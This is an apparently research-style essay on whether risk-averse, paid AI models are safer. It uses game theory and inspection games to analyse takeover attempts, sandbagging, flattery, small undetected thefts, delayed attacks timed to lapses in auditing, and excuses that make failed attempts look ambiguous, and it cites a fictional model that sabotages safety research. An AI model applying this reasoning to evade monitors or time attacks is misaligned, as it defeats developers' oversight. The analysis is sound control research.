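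A CARA agent that refuses a gamble once will also refuse any number of independent copies of it. Other risk-averse agents may refuse one favourable bet but accept a hundred, since the wins and losses tend to even out, so a model with preferences like theirs might start to act as if it were risk-neutral if it expected many chances to attack. If a CARA agent prefers declining a gamble X to taking it, the average of e^(−αX) is greater than 1. For n independent copies of X, the average of e^(−α(X₁ + … + Xₙ)) is the same number raised to the power n, which is also greater than 1, so the agent refuses the whole set. These arguments show that reflection doesn't have to change the model's attitude to risk, but they don't show that training can produce that attitude. *Risk-Averse AIs* itself warns that caution learned from small gambles may not extend to a real chance of takeover.

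A cautious model might even attack to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% risk of a catastrophe that only a successful takeover would prevent. A takeover attempt with a 50% chance of success cuts the risk to 10%. If the model complies, the risk stays at 20%, but in 51% of the cases where the catastrophe happens, the model has $394 to spend on its goals. That leaves a 9.8% risk of a catastrophe with no compensation. At α = 0.01, the payment cancels about 98% of the harm that the model would assign to the catastrophe, so the model still prefers to comply, though only just. This assumes that, even if the catastrophe happens, the money arrives and the model can spend it usefully.

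### Work that nobody can check yet

An untrusted model can also do harm by sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose. Thornley and MacAskill consider a model with a 50% chance of taking over, and a task that would cut this chance to 49%, such as settling a conjecture that matters for safety. Payment for doing the task would matter to the model only in the 51% of cases in which it fails to take over. A risk-neutral model would therefore do the task only for at least 1/51 of the universe, or almost 2%. The model with α = 0.01 would do it for $1.99.

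This works because the developer can check the answer. She can't yet check most research on how to give AI systems the right goals, and if she can't tell good work from bad, she will pay the same for both. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests several partial remedies, including auditing some of the work in depth, asking a different AI system to criticise it, and paying only when people can judge it. If good work would reduce the model's chance of taking over from 50% to zero, and the model estimates a 51% chance of payment, $394 in present value is again enough. If the payment is five years away, the developer would have to promise about $633.

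The condition for a deal is stricter here because bad work can earn money too. The chance of being paid for good work has to exceed the combined chance of a successful takeover or payment for bad work. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of good work, no reward, however large, can make good work the better choice unless they catch more than 5% of bad work.

Critics have argued that paying the model could make matters worse. Suppose the model advises its developer on how to control a much more powerful successor, which will destroy the model if the advice fails. The model can attempt a takeover, with a 50% chance of success. It can flatter the developer with a plan she will like but that won't work, and collect $500 before the successor destroys it. Or it can give honest advice, which will save it and earn it $500 if she accepts the advice, but earn it nothing if she doesn't. Honest advice is better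 than a takeover attempt only if she is more than 50% likely to accept it, and the $500 gives the model a reason to flatter her. Changing α doesn't solve the problem, because the desire for quick money that keeps the model from attacking also tempts it to flatter her.

The objection assumes that the developer pays only for advice she accepts. Under the scheme in *Risk-Averse AIs*, the model earns a $500 wage if it follows instructions and nobody catches it doing anything suspicious, and it can earn a bonus later if its work turns out to be good. Honest advice therefore earns the wage whether or not she accepts it, plus a chance of the bonus, which makes it a better option for the model than flattery. It is also a better option than attempting a takeover, because the difference between nothing and $500 matters much more to a risk-averse model than the difference between $500 and the universe.

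However, a bonus adds little when the wage is generous. At α = 0.01, a certain $500 already provides 99.3% of the maximum utility from money, so even an unlimited bonus adds less than 0.7%. Suppose honest advice has a 50% chance of earning the bonus but raises the model's chance of losing its wage by 0.4 percentage points, perhaps because a reviewer finds the advice suspicious. Apart from any wish to survive the successor, the model would then prefer to flatter. With a wage of $100, the bonus would matter far more, but the threshold would fall to about 63%, leaving much less margin for error in deterring a takeover.

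### Small, safe misconduct

Thornley and MacAskill warn developers against making their models as risk-averse as possible. A more risk-averse model is even less inclined to attempt a takeover, but it may prefer stealing a small amount safely to waiting for a larger payment that might not come.

They compare a 51% chance of $394 for complying with a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10. At α = 0.01, complying has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), or 0.500, while stealing has an expected utility of 0.99 × (1 − e^(−0.1)), or 0.094, so the model complies. At α = 1, even $10 provides almost all the utility that money can bring, so the model simply takes the likelier prize. The next table adds an even chance of taking over, with the prize set at $1 trillion and the risk-neutral values in dollars:

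| Option | Risk-neutral | α = 0.01 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt takeover (50% chance of $1 trillion) | $500 billion | 0.5000 | 0.50 |
| Comply (51% chance of $394) | $201 | 0.5001 | 0.51 |
| Steal (99% chance of $10) | $9.90 | 0.094 | 0.99 |

The risk-neutral model attempts a takeover, the moderately risk-averse one complies, and the very risk-averse one steals. The model switches from complying to stealing when α reaches about 0.07, only seven times the value in Thornley and MacAskill's main example. Even at α = 0.01, the model would steal if it could take $71 instead of $10 at the same odds. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) test for excessive risk aversion by offering models a likelier but smaller payoff, and one model they trained was over-cautious.

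In this comparison, a model that steals gives up its pay. In practice, a model that steals unnoticed would probably stay in use and keep its chance of payment. If it does, even the model with α = 0.01 steals, because stealing then has an expected utility of 0.54. The $10 insures the model against the developer breaking her promise.

The model stops stealing once it is more than about 92% sure of its pay, because it would be risking a nearly certain $394 for an extra $10. At α = 1, it has to be about 99% sure. A risk-neutral model with no chance of taking over would steal even if its pay were certain, since it would gain $10 in 99% of cases and lose $394 in 1%. So extreme caution leads to small thefts mainly when the model also doubts that the developer will pay. If the model is confident enough that it will be paid, risk aversion deters small attacks as well as large ones.

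If payment is unreliable, a very risk-averse model will steal unless the share of thefts the monitor catches is larger than the chance, in the model's view, that it won't be paid. That threshold is about 49% if the model sees a 51% chance of payment, but only 1% if it sees a 99% chance. Risk aversion therefore changes which attacks occur as well as how many. People who can audit only a small share of a model's output will tend to concentrate on the most dangerous possibilities, where a very risk-averse model is least likely to misbehave. They might find nothing there and conclude that the model was complying, while it took small amounts of money or computing power elsewhere.

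## The view that a model willing to gamble is safer because it is caught early

A cautious model that keeps to small, low-risk thefts might also be waiting to launch a much larger attack until people are less able to stop it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raised this objection in the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*. He thought it fairly likely that developers should want risk-seeking models, the opposite of what the report recommends, because such models might try to take over while they were still very unlikely to succeed.

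### A trade that suits both sides

Greenblatt suggests, speculatively, that a takeover attempt with almost no chance of success could be "a great trade" for both the model and humanity. Both can gain on average if the model is risk-seeking, because the attempt is then a good choice by the model's own goals, while people will probably stop it and learn that they have built a misaligned system. That knowledge could help them prevent a later attempt by a more capable system.

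Cautious models, by contrast, might do nothing or accept deals until AI systems are strong enough to win. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* includes a fictional story of this kind (a schemer is a misaligned model that hides its goals to gain power). A model called CoCo-Q subtly sabotages some safety research, but it never attempts a takeover during its short time in use because no opportunity seems worth the risk of getting caught. In December 2028 its developer deploys CoCo-R, a misaligned model that can do all of AI research and development, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover. According to the essay, a big part of the problem was that nobody learned that CoCo-Q was misaligned.

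### When each model attacks

Suppose a model could attack today with a 5% chance of success or wait for a later opportunity with a 50% chance of success, but has only a 5% chance of still being in use by then. If the developer replaces it first, it keeps its deployment value, perhaps because she continues to pay it. As in the earlier worked example, its attack threshold is about 40% if it is risk-averse, 10% if it is risk-neutral and 0.4% if it is risk-seeking.

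Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances of success now and later, s the chance that the model is still in use later, and v its threshold. Attacking now has an expected utility of p₁. Waiting has an expected utility of

(1 − s)v + s × max(p₂, v),

because a model that is still in use can then attack or keep complying, whichever it prefers. The results are as follows:

| Attitude to risk | Attack now | Wait, if the later chance is 50% | Wait, if the later chance is 30% |
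|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 0.05 | 0.401 | 0.396 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.05 | 0.120 | 0.110 |
| Risk-seeking | 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.019 |

The risk-seeking model attacks now. The other two wait, and both attack if they are still in use when the 50% opportunity arrives. If the later chance is only 30%, only the risk-neutral model attacks then, because the risk-averse model would rather keep complying and the risk-seeking model has already made its attempt.

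The risk-seeking model attacks early mainly because it expects the developer to replace it. Liking risk does not by itself make a model impatient. Waiting is worth at least s × p₂ to any model, and when s is 10%, this equals the value of attacking now. Above 10%, no model attacks early, however much it likes risk. The risk-seeking model in the example prefers to wait once s is a little over 9%. A model that expects its successors to share its goals has even less reason to hurry, since one of them could attack later and achieve the same thing.

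The example also depends on what happens to a replaced model. If it gets nothing and the later chance is 50%, waiting is worth only 0.025 to each of the three models, so they all attack now. A developer who promises to keep paying retired models therefore makes early attempts less likely, whether or not she wants that.

Better monitoring can also postpone an attack. If the developer's checks reduce an attack's chance of success today from 5% to 2% but leave its chance of success later at 50%, even the risk-seeking model waits.

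### Deterring an attack and delaying it

Monitoring deters a model permanently only if the model's chance of success never rises above its threshold. If the chance does rise above it, monitoring has only delayed the attack, and the later attack is more likely to succeed than the one it replaced. If both models judge their chances correctly, the risk-averse model's first attempt will have at least a 40% chance of success, while the risk-seeking model might try with a chance below 1%.

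Paying the model widens this gap. The model with a secure $500 wage and a 99.3% threshold would almost certainly win if it ever attacked. Another commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* worried that the proposal might only delay takeover attempts until they are more likely to work. The commenter still thought it could be a good backup plan if developers can't pause and their models are probably misaligned but have less than about an 80% chance of taking over.

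Delay has some value even if it doesn't last. In the illustration, the developer replaces a patient model in 95% of cases before its opportunity comes. The model has a 50% chance of success in the remaining 5%, so its total chance of taking over is 2.5%, half the risk-seeking model's 5%.

However, the developer learns very little from a patient model. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is misaligned. If she knows that a misaligned model would be risk-seeking and attack immediately, as in the illustration, she can conclude after an uneventful first month that this one is aligned. But if she knows that a misaligned model would wait, she should still think the chance is 50% after the same uneventful month.

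### How much a failed attempt has to achieve

Greenblatt's argument therefore depends on what people do with the information from a failed attempt. To continue the illustration, suppose there is a 30% chance that a successor will take over if nobody discovers that the present model is misaligned. Catching the present model in an attack lets the developer reduce this to 15%. With the risk-seeking model, the total chance of a takeover, by that model or a successor, is

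5% + 95% × 15% = 19.3%.

With a risk-averse model that waits for its 50% opportunity, it is

2.5% + 2.5% × 15% + 95% × 30% = 31.4%.

The middle term covers the cases in which the risk-averse model attacks later and fails.

With these numbers the developer is much safer with the gambler. The gambler is still safer as long as catching it reduces the later risk from 30% to about 28% or less. If catching it makes no difference to the later risk, the gambler is slightly worse, at 33.5% against 31.8%.

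The comparison changes a lot if early attempts are more likely to succeed. If the gambler has a 20% chance of success today, catching it has to reduce the later risk to about 14%, less than half of what it was. So the argument is good if early attempts almost always fail and people respond to them sensibly. Thornley, replying to Greenblatt, doubted both conditions.

### What people would learn from a failed attempt

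Thornley's first worry was that a risk-neutral model won't attempt a takeover unless it has a real chance of success. Using illustrative figures from another post, he estimated that this chance would have to exceed 1%, which he considered a fairly big risk to take in the near term.

This worry is weaker than it looks, because the model acts on its own estimate of its chances, which can be wrong. A developer could in principle present a fake opportunity that cannot succeed. A model with a threshold of 0.4% would take an apparent 50% chance of success even if it was 95% sure it was being tested, because it would still put its overall chance of success at 2.5%. A more cautious model, with a threshold above 2.5%, would decline. Willingness to gamble therefore makes a model easier to catch without real danger, though outsiders might find a staged test less alarming than an attack on a real system.

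Thornley also argued that an attempt produces convincing evidence only if it gets far, and that attempts which get far are more likely to succeed. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 75 fail so early that people can argue about what the model was doing. The other 25 get far enough to convince almost anyone, and 5 of those succeed. Each attempt has only a 5% chance of success, but there is one takeover for every four convincing failures.

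Even a clear failure might not persuade people to act. Thornley expects them to object that shutting systems down would be costly, that AIs sometimes behave strangely, that one company made an isolated mistake, or that the whole thing is a plot by people who want to stop AI. People outside the company might never hear about the failure. A capable model could also prepare an excuse, for instance that it had acted in humanity's best interest, so that a failed attempt would look ambiguous.

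He added that if it is good for near-future models to attempt takeovers, people working on AI safety should probably be doing something radically different. The timing example gives one reason to agree. If early attempts are valuable, a developer could monitor too much early on, a conclusion few people in the field would accept.

Greenblatt conceded that people may well dismiss strong evidence or find it unclear. He still thought a failed takeover attempt would persuade them far more than anything a developer could get from a deal.

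The value of catching a model early also depends on how the developer responds. If she just retrains the model until the attempts stop, she may have given it better goals or only taught it to wait for a better opportunity. In the second case, the early failure would have made her more confident but not much safer.

### Paying for the evidence instead

Developers might be able to get evidence of misalignment without an attack. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether making models risk-averse would remove "warning shots", incidents that alert people to a danger before it becomes catastrophic. MacAskill replied that a model could accept payment to provide compelling evidence that it or other models were misaligned. He thought this would have a similar effect to a warning shot without the damage.

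In Thornley's example, a developer could give a risk-averse model a small sum and let it buy whatever it wants. If it buys paperclips, the developer learns something about its goals, and researchers can study it as they would a model caught in an attack. The developer could also pay it to find security vulnerabilities, monitor other untrusted models, or reveal signals that AI systems use to collude. Thornley thought that if the only benefit of risk aversion were fewer takeover attempts in the near term, it would be unclear whether risk-averse or risk-neutral models were better. He favored risk-averse models because of what developers could buy from them.

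Greenblatt disagreed most about the quality of this evidence. He argued that the public would take a failed takeover much more seriously than a report that a model in a laboratory had accepted a deal and provided some complex evidence. Thornley responded with a simpler experiment that anyone with access to the model could repeat. The user gives the model some money, tells it to donate the money to a particular charity, promises no consequences if it doesn't, and says she will conclude it is misaligned if it spends the money on anything else. A misaligned, risk-averse model would spend the money on something else.

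This would be more persuasive than a confession, since a model might confess falsely if confessing were well rewarded. But it works only if the model believes the promise about consequences, and a model that knows it is about to reveal its misalignment has good reason to doubt it.

Greenblatt also worried that training for risk aversion might produce paranoid schemers that never take risks and so never take deals. Such a model could be refusing deals irrationally, or it might value not appearing to do something bad as an end in itself.

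Even a rational model could refuse the deal. To the model with α = 0.01 and a secure $500 wage, an extra $1,000 for revealing its misalignment is worth very little. If it sees even a 1% chance that the developer will respond by cutting off all its money, it is better off staying quiet. With a secure wage of only $100, it would accept unless it thought the chance of losing everything was above about 37%. A high wage therefore makes the model less likely to attack and less likely to reveal itself.

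In the illustration, the more risk-averse models refuse a deal, the more the evidence from it has to reduce the later risk for the developer to be better off with them than with gamblers. If they all accept, the evidence has to reduce that risk from 30% to about 19%. This is a smaller reduction than a failed attack achieves, but it is enough because a deal doesn't carry a 5% chance of immediate takeover. If a quarter of the models refuse and wait to attack, the deal has to reduce the later risk to 15%, as a failed attack does. If half refuse, it has to reduce it to about 7%.

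Greenblatt suspects that companies won't want to deploy an obviously misaligned model, even one that works well for pay, and will instead keep adjusting it until it stops taking deals. He thinks this may be a mistake because it might select for models with more worrying motives. The reluctance to deploy is less of a problem if the model has a limited role among several AI systems.

Even so, Greenblatt guessed that, on balance, developers should prefer risk-averse models to risk-neutral ones if they could choose. This is partly because evidence of misalignment has sharply diminishing returns. One clear case may change people's minds and a tenth would add little, whereas useful work from paid models continues to be valuable. He suggested that a mix might be ideal, with the risk-neutral models used in experiments, and Thornley agreed that this could be good.

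This guess doesn't quite withdraw his original claim, which was mainly about risk-seeking models. In the timing example, risk-neutral models are arguably the worst of the three, because they are patient enough to hide their misalignment but still attack later at a 30% chance of success, which the risk-averse model would turn down. Someone could consistently rank the risk-seeking model best, the risk-averse model second and the risk-neutral model last, if the risk-seeking model's early attempts were harmless enough.

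Greenblatt thought the most important disagreement was whether training can produce the right attitude to risk. He finds it somewhat implausible that a badly misaligned model trained to be risk-averse would stay risk-averse when it had a real opportunity to take over. Thornley isn't confident that it would either, but thinks the chance is high enough to justify larger experiments. The same doubt applies to training a model to be risk-seeking. If that training failed without the developer noticing, she would take the absence of early takeover attempts as good news.

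### Early attempts made by mistake

A model might also attack early because it has misjudged its chances. In the timing example, the risk-averse model attacks today if it believes its chance of success is 45%, even if the true figure is 5%. An observer could not distinguish this attempt from the risk-seeking model's.

Errors of this kind are probably common among the first models to attack. Suppose 100 risk-neutral models each have a 5% chance of success today. Ninety of them estimate this correctly and wait, while ten think the chance is 20% and attack. Every attack then comes from the 10% of models that are overconfident. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the value of the prize.

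Less capable models presumably make more of these mistakes. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expected that the first systems able to take over would vary in how rational they are. Some would probably try to break out early whether or not that made sense, and others would wait even when waiting was a bad choice. Another commenter expected capable systems to be more rational than this.

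If the first attempts come from models misjudging their chances, developers may get warning shots even from quite risk-averse models, without making them risk-seeking. But these warnings would become rarer as models got better at judging their chances. A developer who caught several clumsy attempts by one generation and none by the next might think she had solved the problem, when the newer models had the same goals and thresholds for acting but better estimates.

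To tell the two explanations apart, she would have to change what the model believes about its chances of success. If she gave it convincing evidence that the monitor catches 95% of attacks, an overconfident risk-averse model would stop trying. A risk-seeking model with a threshold of 0.4% would take the remaining 5% chance if it didn't expect a better one. She could stop the first model by giving it accurate information about the monitor. To stop the second, she would have to raise the detection rate above 99.6% or give the model much more to lose.

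## Whether the monitor can commit to an audit rate

A high detection rate deters a model only if the developer maintains it after the attacks stop. Audits take people's time, and a developer who has found nothing for months has a reason to cut back. A model that expected this could wait until the developer audited less, and then attack.

The earlier examples left out this problem by treating the detection rate as fixed. The political scientist George Tsebelis called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes it as mistaking a contest with an opponent for a decision made alone. A driver commits the fallacy if he considers how likely the police are to stop him but forgets that they adjust their patrols to how many people are speeding.

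### The inspection game

Tsebelis made his point with the inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to pay for an inspection and someone else decides whether to break the rules. In the simplest version that *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes, neither sees the other's choice before choosing.

Here the developer is the inspector. Suppose an audit costs her 1 and always detects an attack, and an attack that she misses costs her 20. The model's utilities are the same as before, with 0 for getting caught, v for continued deployment and 1 for a successful attack:

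| | Model complies | Model attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer audits | Developer −1, model v | Developer −1, model 0 |
| Developer doesn't audit | Developer 0, model v | Developer −20, model 1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer never audits, the model attacks. If the model always attacks, the developer audits every time, so the model does better to comply. But if the model always complies, the developer does better to stop auditing. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each side choosing at random with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

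The developer's payoffs determine how often the model attacks. Auditing lowers her payoff by 1 whatever the model does. If the model attacks with probability x, not auditing lowers her payoff by 20x on average. She is indifferent when 20x = 1, so x is 5%. If the model attacked more often, she would always audit and catch it. If it attacked less often, she would never audit, and it could attack freely.

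The audit rate depends on the model's choice between attacking and not attacking. Every audit detects an attack if there is one, so the model is indifferent when the chance of no audit equals its attack threshold, v. The developer therefore audits with probability 1 − v.

The attack rate depends only on the developer's payoffs, and the audit rate only on the model's. In the usual version with criminals and police, the crime rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching an offender, and the inspection rate equals the gain from the crime divided by the penalty. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate and leaves the crime rate unchanged, which Ishikawa and Fontanari call the central paradox of the game.

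### Fewer audits, but just as many attacks

In the running example, deployment is worth 10 units to the model and a successful attack 100. These are the equilibrium results for 1,000 separate decisions:

| Attitude to risk | Attacks | Audits | Successful attacks | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (α = 0.05) | 50 | 604 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Risk-neutral | 50 | 900 | 5 | 1,000 |
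| Risk-seeking (α = −0.05) | 50 | 996 | 0.2 | 1,000 |

All three models attack 5% of the time. The developer audits the risk-averse model a third less often than the risk-neutral one, so four times as many attacks succeed. She saves 296 on audits but loses another 296 to the attacks she misses. Her total cost is 1,000 with each model because she is indifferent between her equilibrium strategy and auditing every task.

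The risk-averse model gains from its caution because the developer watches it less closely. It gets 11.5 units on average, compared with 10 for the risk-neutral model and 9.5 for the risk-seeking one. Engelmann and Steiner (2006), in *The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2\*2 Games*, found more generally that moderate risk aversion often raises a player's expected payoff in equilibria of this kind.

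Paying the model has the same effect. In the earlier example, a risk-averse model with a secure $500 wage had an attack threshold of 99.3%. Without commitment, the developer would audit it about 7 times in 1,000, and it would still attack 50 times and nearly always succeed. She would be no better off and would also have to pay the wages.

Attacks in this equilibrium become rarer only if the developer's payoffs or her attitude to risk change. If she lost 0.2 per audit instead of 1, the attack rate would fall to 1%. If she had CARA preferences with an α of 0.05, she would worry more about losing 20, so the model could attack only 3% of the time before she audited everything. Attacks would also be rarer if they did more harm, but the expected damage would stay the same. If she lost 2,000 from each missed attack, the risk-averse model would attack once in 2,000 decisions, and she would still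 lose 396 per 1,000 decisions to missed attacks.

The developer's doubts about whether the model is misaligned make things worse. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is, a misaligned model can attack 10% of the time, because the overall chance of an attack is still 5%. If she thinks the chance is only 4%, her expected loss per unaudited task is just 0.8 even if a misaligned model always attacks. So she would never audit, and a misaligned model would attack every time and succeed.

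### What the developer gains by committing

Suppose the developer can fix her audit rate in advance and the model can rely on her to keep to it. If she sets the rate slightly above the equilibrium rate for that model, it will not attack. She then audits only slightly more than before and no longer loses anything to attacks.

Her cost per 1,000 decisions falls from 1,000 to about 604 with the risk-averse model, 900 with the risk-neutral one and 996 with the risk-seeking one. Risk aversion now benefits her, because the risk-averse model costs her the least to deter. Paying the model also benefits her, because the model with the $500 wage needs hardly any audits.

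Commitment helps this much because the model can choose not to attack. It doesn't improve the defender's result in the zero-sum airport-guarding games, where the attacker doesn't have that option. Blocki and colleagues note that in their audit games the defender does better by committing than in any equilibrium without commitment. Commitment also makes the other side's decision simpler and more predictable, since it only has to respond to a known rate.

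However, committing to the wrong rate can lead to large losses. If the developer fixes the rate at 61% and the model is risk-neutral, it attacks every time and succeeds 39% of the time, so she loses 8,410 per 1,000 decisions. A rate just above 90% would deter both models and reduce her loss to about 900. She should choose the lower rate only if she is more than 96% sure that the model is the risk-averse one. In practice she would probably discover her mistake quickly, because she would catch most of the attacks, but this would help little if the first successful attack were catastrophic.

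A risk-averse model is also easier to deter when audits can miss attacks. If an audit detects 80% of attacks, the developer can deter the risk-averse model by auditing about 76% of the time. She cannot deter the risk-neutral model even by auditing everything, since an attack would still have a 20% chance of success.

Rates this high are unrealistic if people have to examine the work at random. If a good monitor chooses what they examine, they can be much more likely to check an attack than a piece of ordinary work.

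### A rate that the model believes and the developer keeps

To commit to an audit rate, the developer has to stick to it, and the model has to know the rate and believe the developer will keep to it. Game theorists call this arrangement inspector leadership. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* studies games in which the inspector credibly announces a strategy in advance. *Inspection games*, a survey in a handbook of game theory, argues that the idea applies naturally to inspections.

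In Blocki and colleagues' account, the party being audited learns the audit rate by watching the auditor, or the auditor publishes it. They consider publication good practice because an audit scheme should still work when everyone knows how it operates. An AI model may struggle to learn the rate by watching. If it starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, it cannot count audits and must rely on what its developer tells it. It then has the same reasons to doubt the rate she states as it has to doubt a promise of payment. If the risk-averse model thinks the rate is 50% when it is really 61%, it attacks, and the developer pays for audits that don't deter it.

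A hidden audit rate is also hard to infer from the penalty. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) tested this with 675 people in groups of three. One person in each group could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. That person saw the fine, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the chance of detection. Another member had set that chance at one of five levels from 25% to 85%. When someone had chosen the fine deliberately, the people setting the detection rate tended to choose a higher rate if the fine was higher. But the potential takers' average estimate of the rate hardly changed with the fine, because they disagreed about the direction. About 34% expected more detection at higher fines, 33% expected less and 20% expected no difference.

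Sticking to the audit rate is probably the hardest part. Once the risk-averse model complies, the developer pays for 604 audits in every 1,000 decisions and finds nothing. On any given day she would save money by skipping them, as long as the model didn't find out. She can make skipping harder by having software select the audits at random, but software alone is a weak commitment because she can change it. She can also give an outside body the right to check that the audits happen.

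An outside body would have to count audits, not just caught attacks. The developer would catch no attacks if she audited 61% of the time and the model complied, but also if she never audited and the model always attacked successfully. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper on delegated monitoring, studies an authority that can see only how many offenders its monitor detects. When several levels of monitoring effort would produce the same number of detections, the authority can get the monitor to adopt only the lowest. A harsher punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum effort the authority can get from the monitor.

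The developer also needs enough people with the right skills. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up to the original audit games paper, models auditors who can each check only one target at a time, and only certain targets. Suppose only two specialists can audit four equally important parts of a system. If they divide their time equally, they can audit each part at most half the time, which is too little to deter even the risk-averse model. Hiring more auditors without the specialists' skills would not help.

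### Training a model and its auditor together

An AI auditor can also lose its reason to audit. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the inspection-game result for two AI systems that learn from rewards, a solver and an auditor. The solver either answers properly or gives a persuasive but wrong answer, and the auditor decides whether to have the answer checked.

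The solver receives a reward r_A unless a check catches it misbehaving, in which case it receives the lower reward r_M. Misbehaviour also brings it an extra benefit Ω, for instance because earlier training rewarded answers that merely sounded right. The auditor earns r_catch for catching a bad answer, and pays r_audit for each check and r_fp for each false alarm. In the mixed equilibrium,

chance of a proper answer = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

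chance of an audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

With a reward of 20 for a catch, an audit cost of 1 and no penalty for false alarms, the solver answers properly 95% of the time, which matches the 5% attack rate above. A harsher punishment lowers r_M, so the auditor checks less often and the solver behaves no better.

The solver in this model maximises its average reward, so the paper doesn't examine attitudes to risk. It uses "incentive" to mean only that training makes some behaviour more likely, and doesn't assume that the systems reason about rewards. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that training generally won't settle at the mixed equilibrium. They therefore propose changing the rewards during training to keep the solver behaving well without constant audits.

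They tested this on programming problems, using two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small language model, as solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or declined. Training lasted 80 rounds, and the solver learned before the auditor in each round. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently produced good results, with missed errors counting as the worst outcome. The researchers compared this method with training under fixed rewards and with training the solver alone.

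| Training method | Wrong answers on held-out problems, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The share of wrong answers was 52% lower than under the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, 56.75% of answers were wrong, compared with 84% when rewards were 0 or 1.

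Much of this improvement came from the solver declining to answer. It tended to decline harder problems. When the researchers forced it to answer the held-out problems it had declined, it failed on 86% of them, compared with 58% across the whole set. But on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems overall than the model trained with rewards of 0 or 1. A solver can also achieve a low error rate by declining almost every problem. In a separate run, a solver that trained alone and earned a small reward for declining gave wrong answers only 1% of the time, because it declined 97.5% of the problems.

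The run with fixed default rewards most resembles the developer who stops auditing. By round 46, its auditor was declining to write a test 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor with too little reason to keep checking. This explanation is doubtful, because the solver was still wrong on about 60% of held-out responses at the end of training. Under the default rewards, the auditor also lost 2 points for an invalid test and gained only 1 for catching an error. In the run with rewards of 0 or 1, which had no such penalties, the auditor stayed active although the solver was about as unreliable. The collapse shows that an auditor can stop auditing under rewards that look reasonable, but it may have stopped here because good tests were hard to write.

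The researchers ran each method only once, and a wrong program from a small model is usually an honest mistake, so these experiments provide little evidence about deterring deliberate attacks. Their proposal for random review is more relevant to commitment. A judge would examine every answer the auditor flags plus a fixed share of the rest, which sets a minimum rate that doesn't depend on the auditor's incentives. A 1% minimum would be enough to deter the risk-averse model with the secure $500 wage if the judge made no mistakes, but it would be far too low to deter any of the three models in the running example. Agarwal and colleagues likewise warn that random review doesn't guarantee deterrence unless the penalty is large enough relative to the temptation.

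### Inspection games in the laboratory

Experiments with people give more direct evidence on how penalties affect audits. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 people played an inspection game for 30 rounds at the University of Leipzig. They first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from each other, and the other half were inspectors. For each theft, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Inspectors spent 5 points on each inspection and received 10 if they caught a thief.

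The penalty for being caught stealing was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some groups started with the low penalty and others with the high one, so the researchers could separate the effects of the penalty and of practice. In equilibrium, people should steal half the time under both penalties, but the inspection rate should drop from 83% to 20% when the penalty rises.

The higher penalty reduced inspections, but by less than the theory predicts. It also reduced theft, which shouldn't happen according to the theory. With the high penalty, people inspected more and stole less than in equilibrium, and with the low penalty they inspected less and stole more. Both effects were statistically significant, and the effect on theft seemed to be stronger.

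Risk aversion cannot explain the fall in theft. It would take fewer inspections to deter risk-averse thieves, but the equilibrium rate of theft would still depend only on the inspectors' payoffs, which did not change. Rauhut and Junker compared the data with simulations of players who misjudge the chance of detection or choose partly at random. They attribute the fall to limits on people's strategic reasoning, and conclude that punishment works because people are not fully rational.

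In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) varied the inspectors' incentives instead, with 200 participants. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but they also increased inspections, which the theory does not predict. Rauhut says an earlier experiment, from *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), confirmed that higher penalties reduce inspections but not crime. Rauhut and Junker's results support only the claim about inspections. In both of the experiments that departed from the equilibrium, people responded to their own incentives as well as their opponents'.

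Penalties may also matter because people learn by copying each other. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated groups of citizens and inspectors who imitate whoever is doing better. In very large groups, crime and inspection rates rose and fell in cycles. In smaller groups, chance eventually led everyone to behave the same way, and high penalties made crime more likely to die out. Penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime also worked well, while medium ones did worst. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the penalty made no difference, and crime that started out rare eventually took over. Inspecting isn't worthwhile when there is little crime to find, so the few inspectors stopped, and nothing then held crime back. An audit team that copies whatever seems to save time could stop auditing for the same reason.

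If developers and models behaved like the people in Leipzig, the developer would keep auditing more than the theory predicts, so a risk-averse model would attack less often than a risk-neutral one even without commitment. But if Rauhut and Junker are right about the cause, this protection comes from mistakes in strategic reasoning. A more capable model would probably make fewer of them and notice sooner when audits had become rare.

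## What studies of human offenders show about risk and detection

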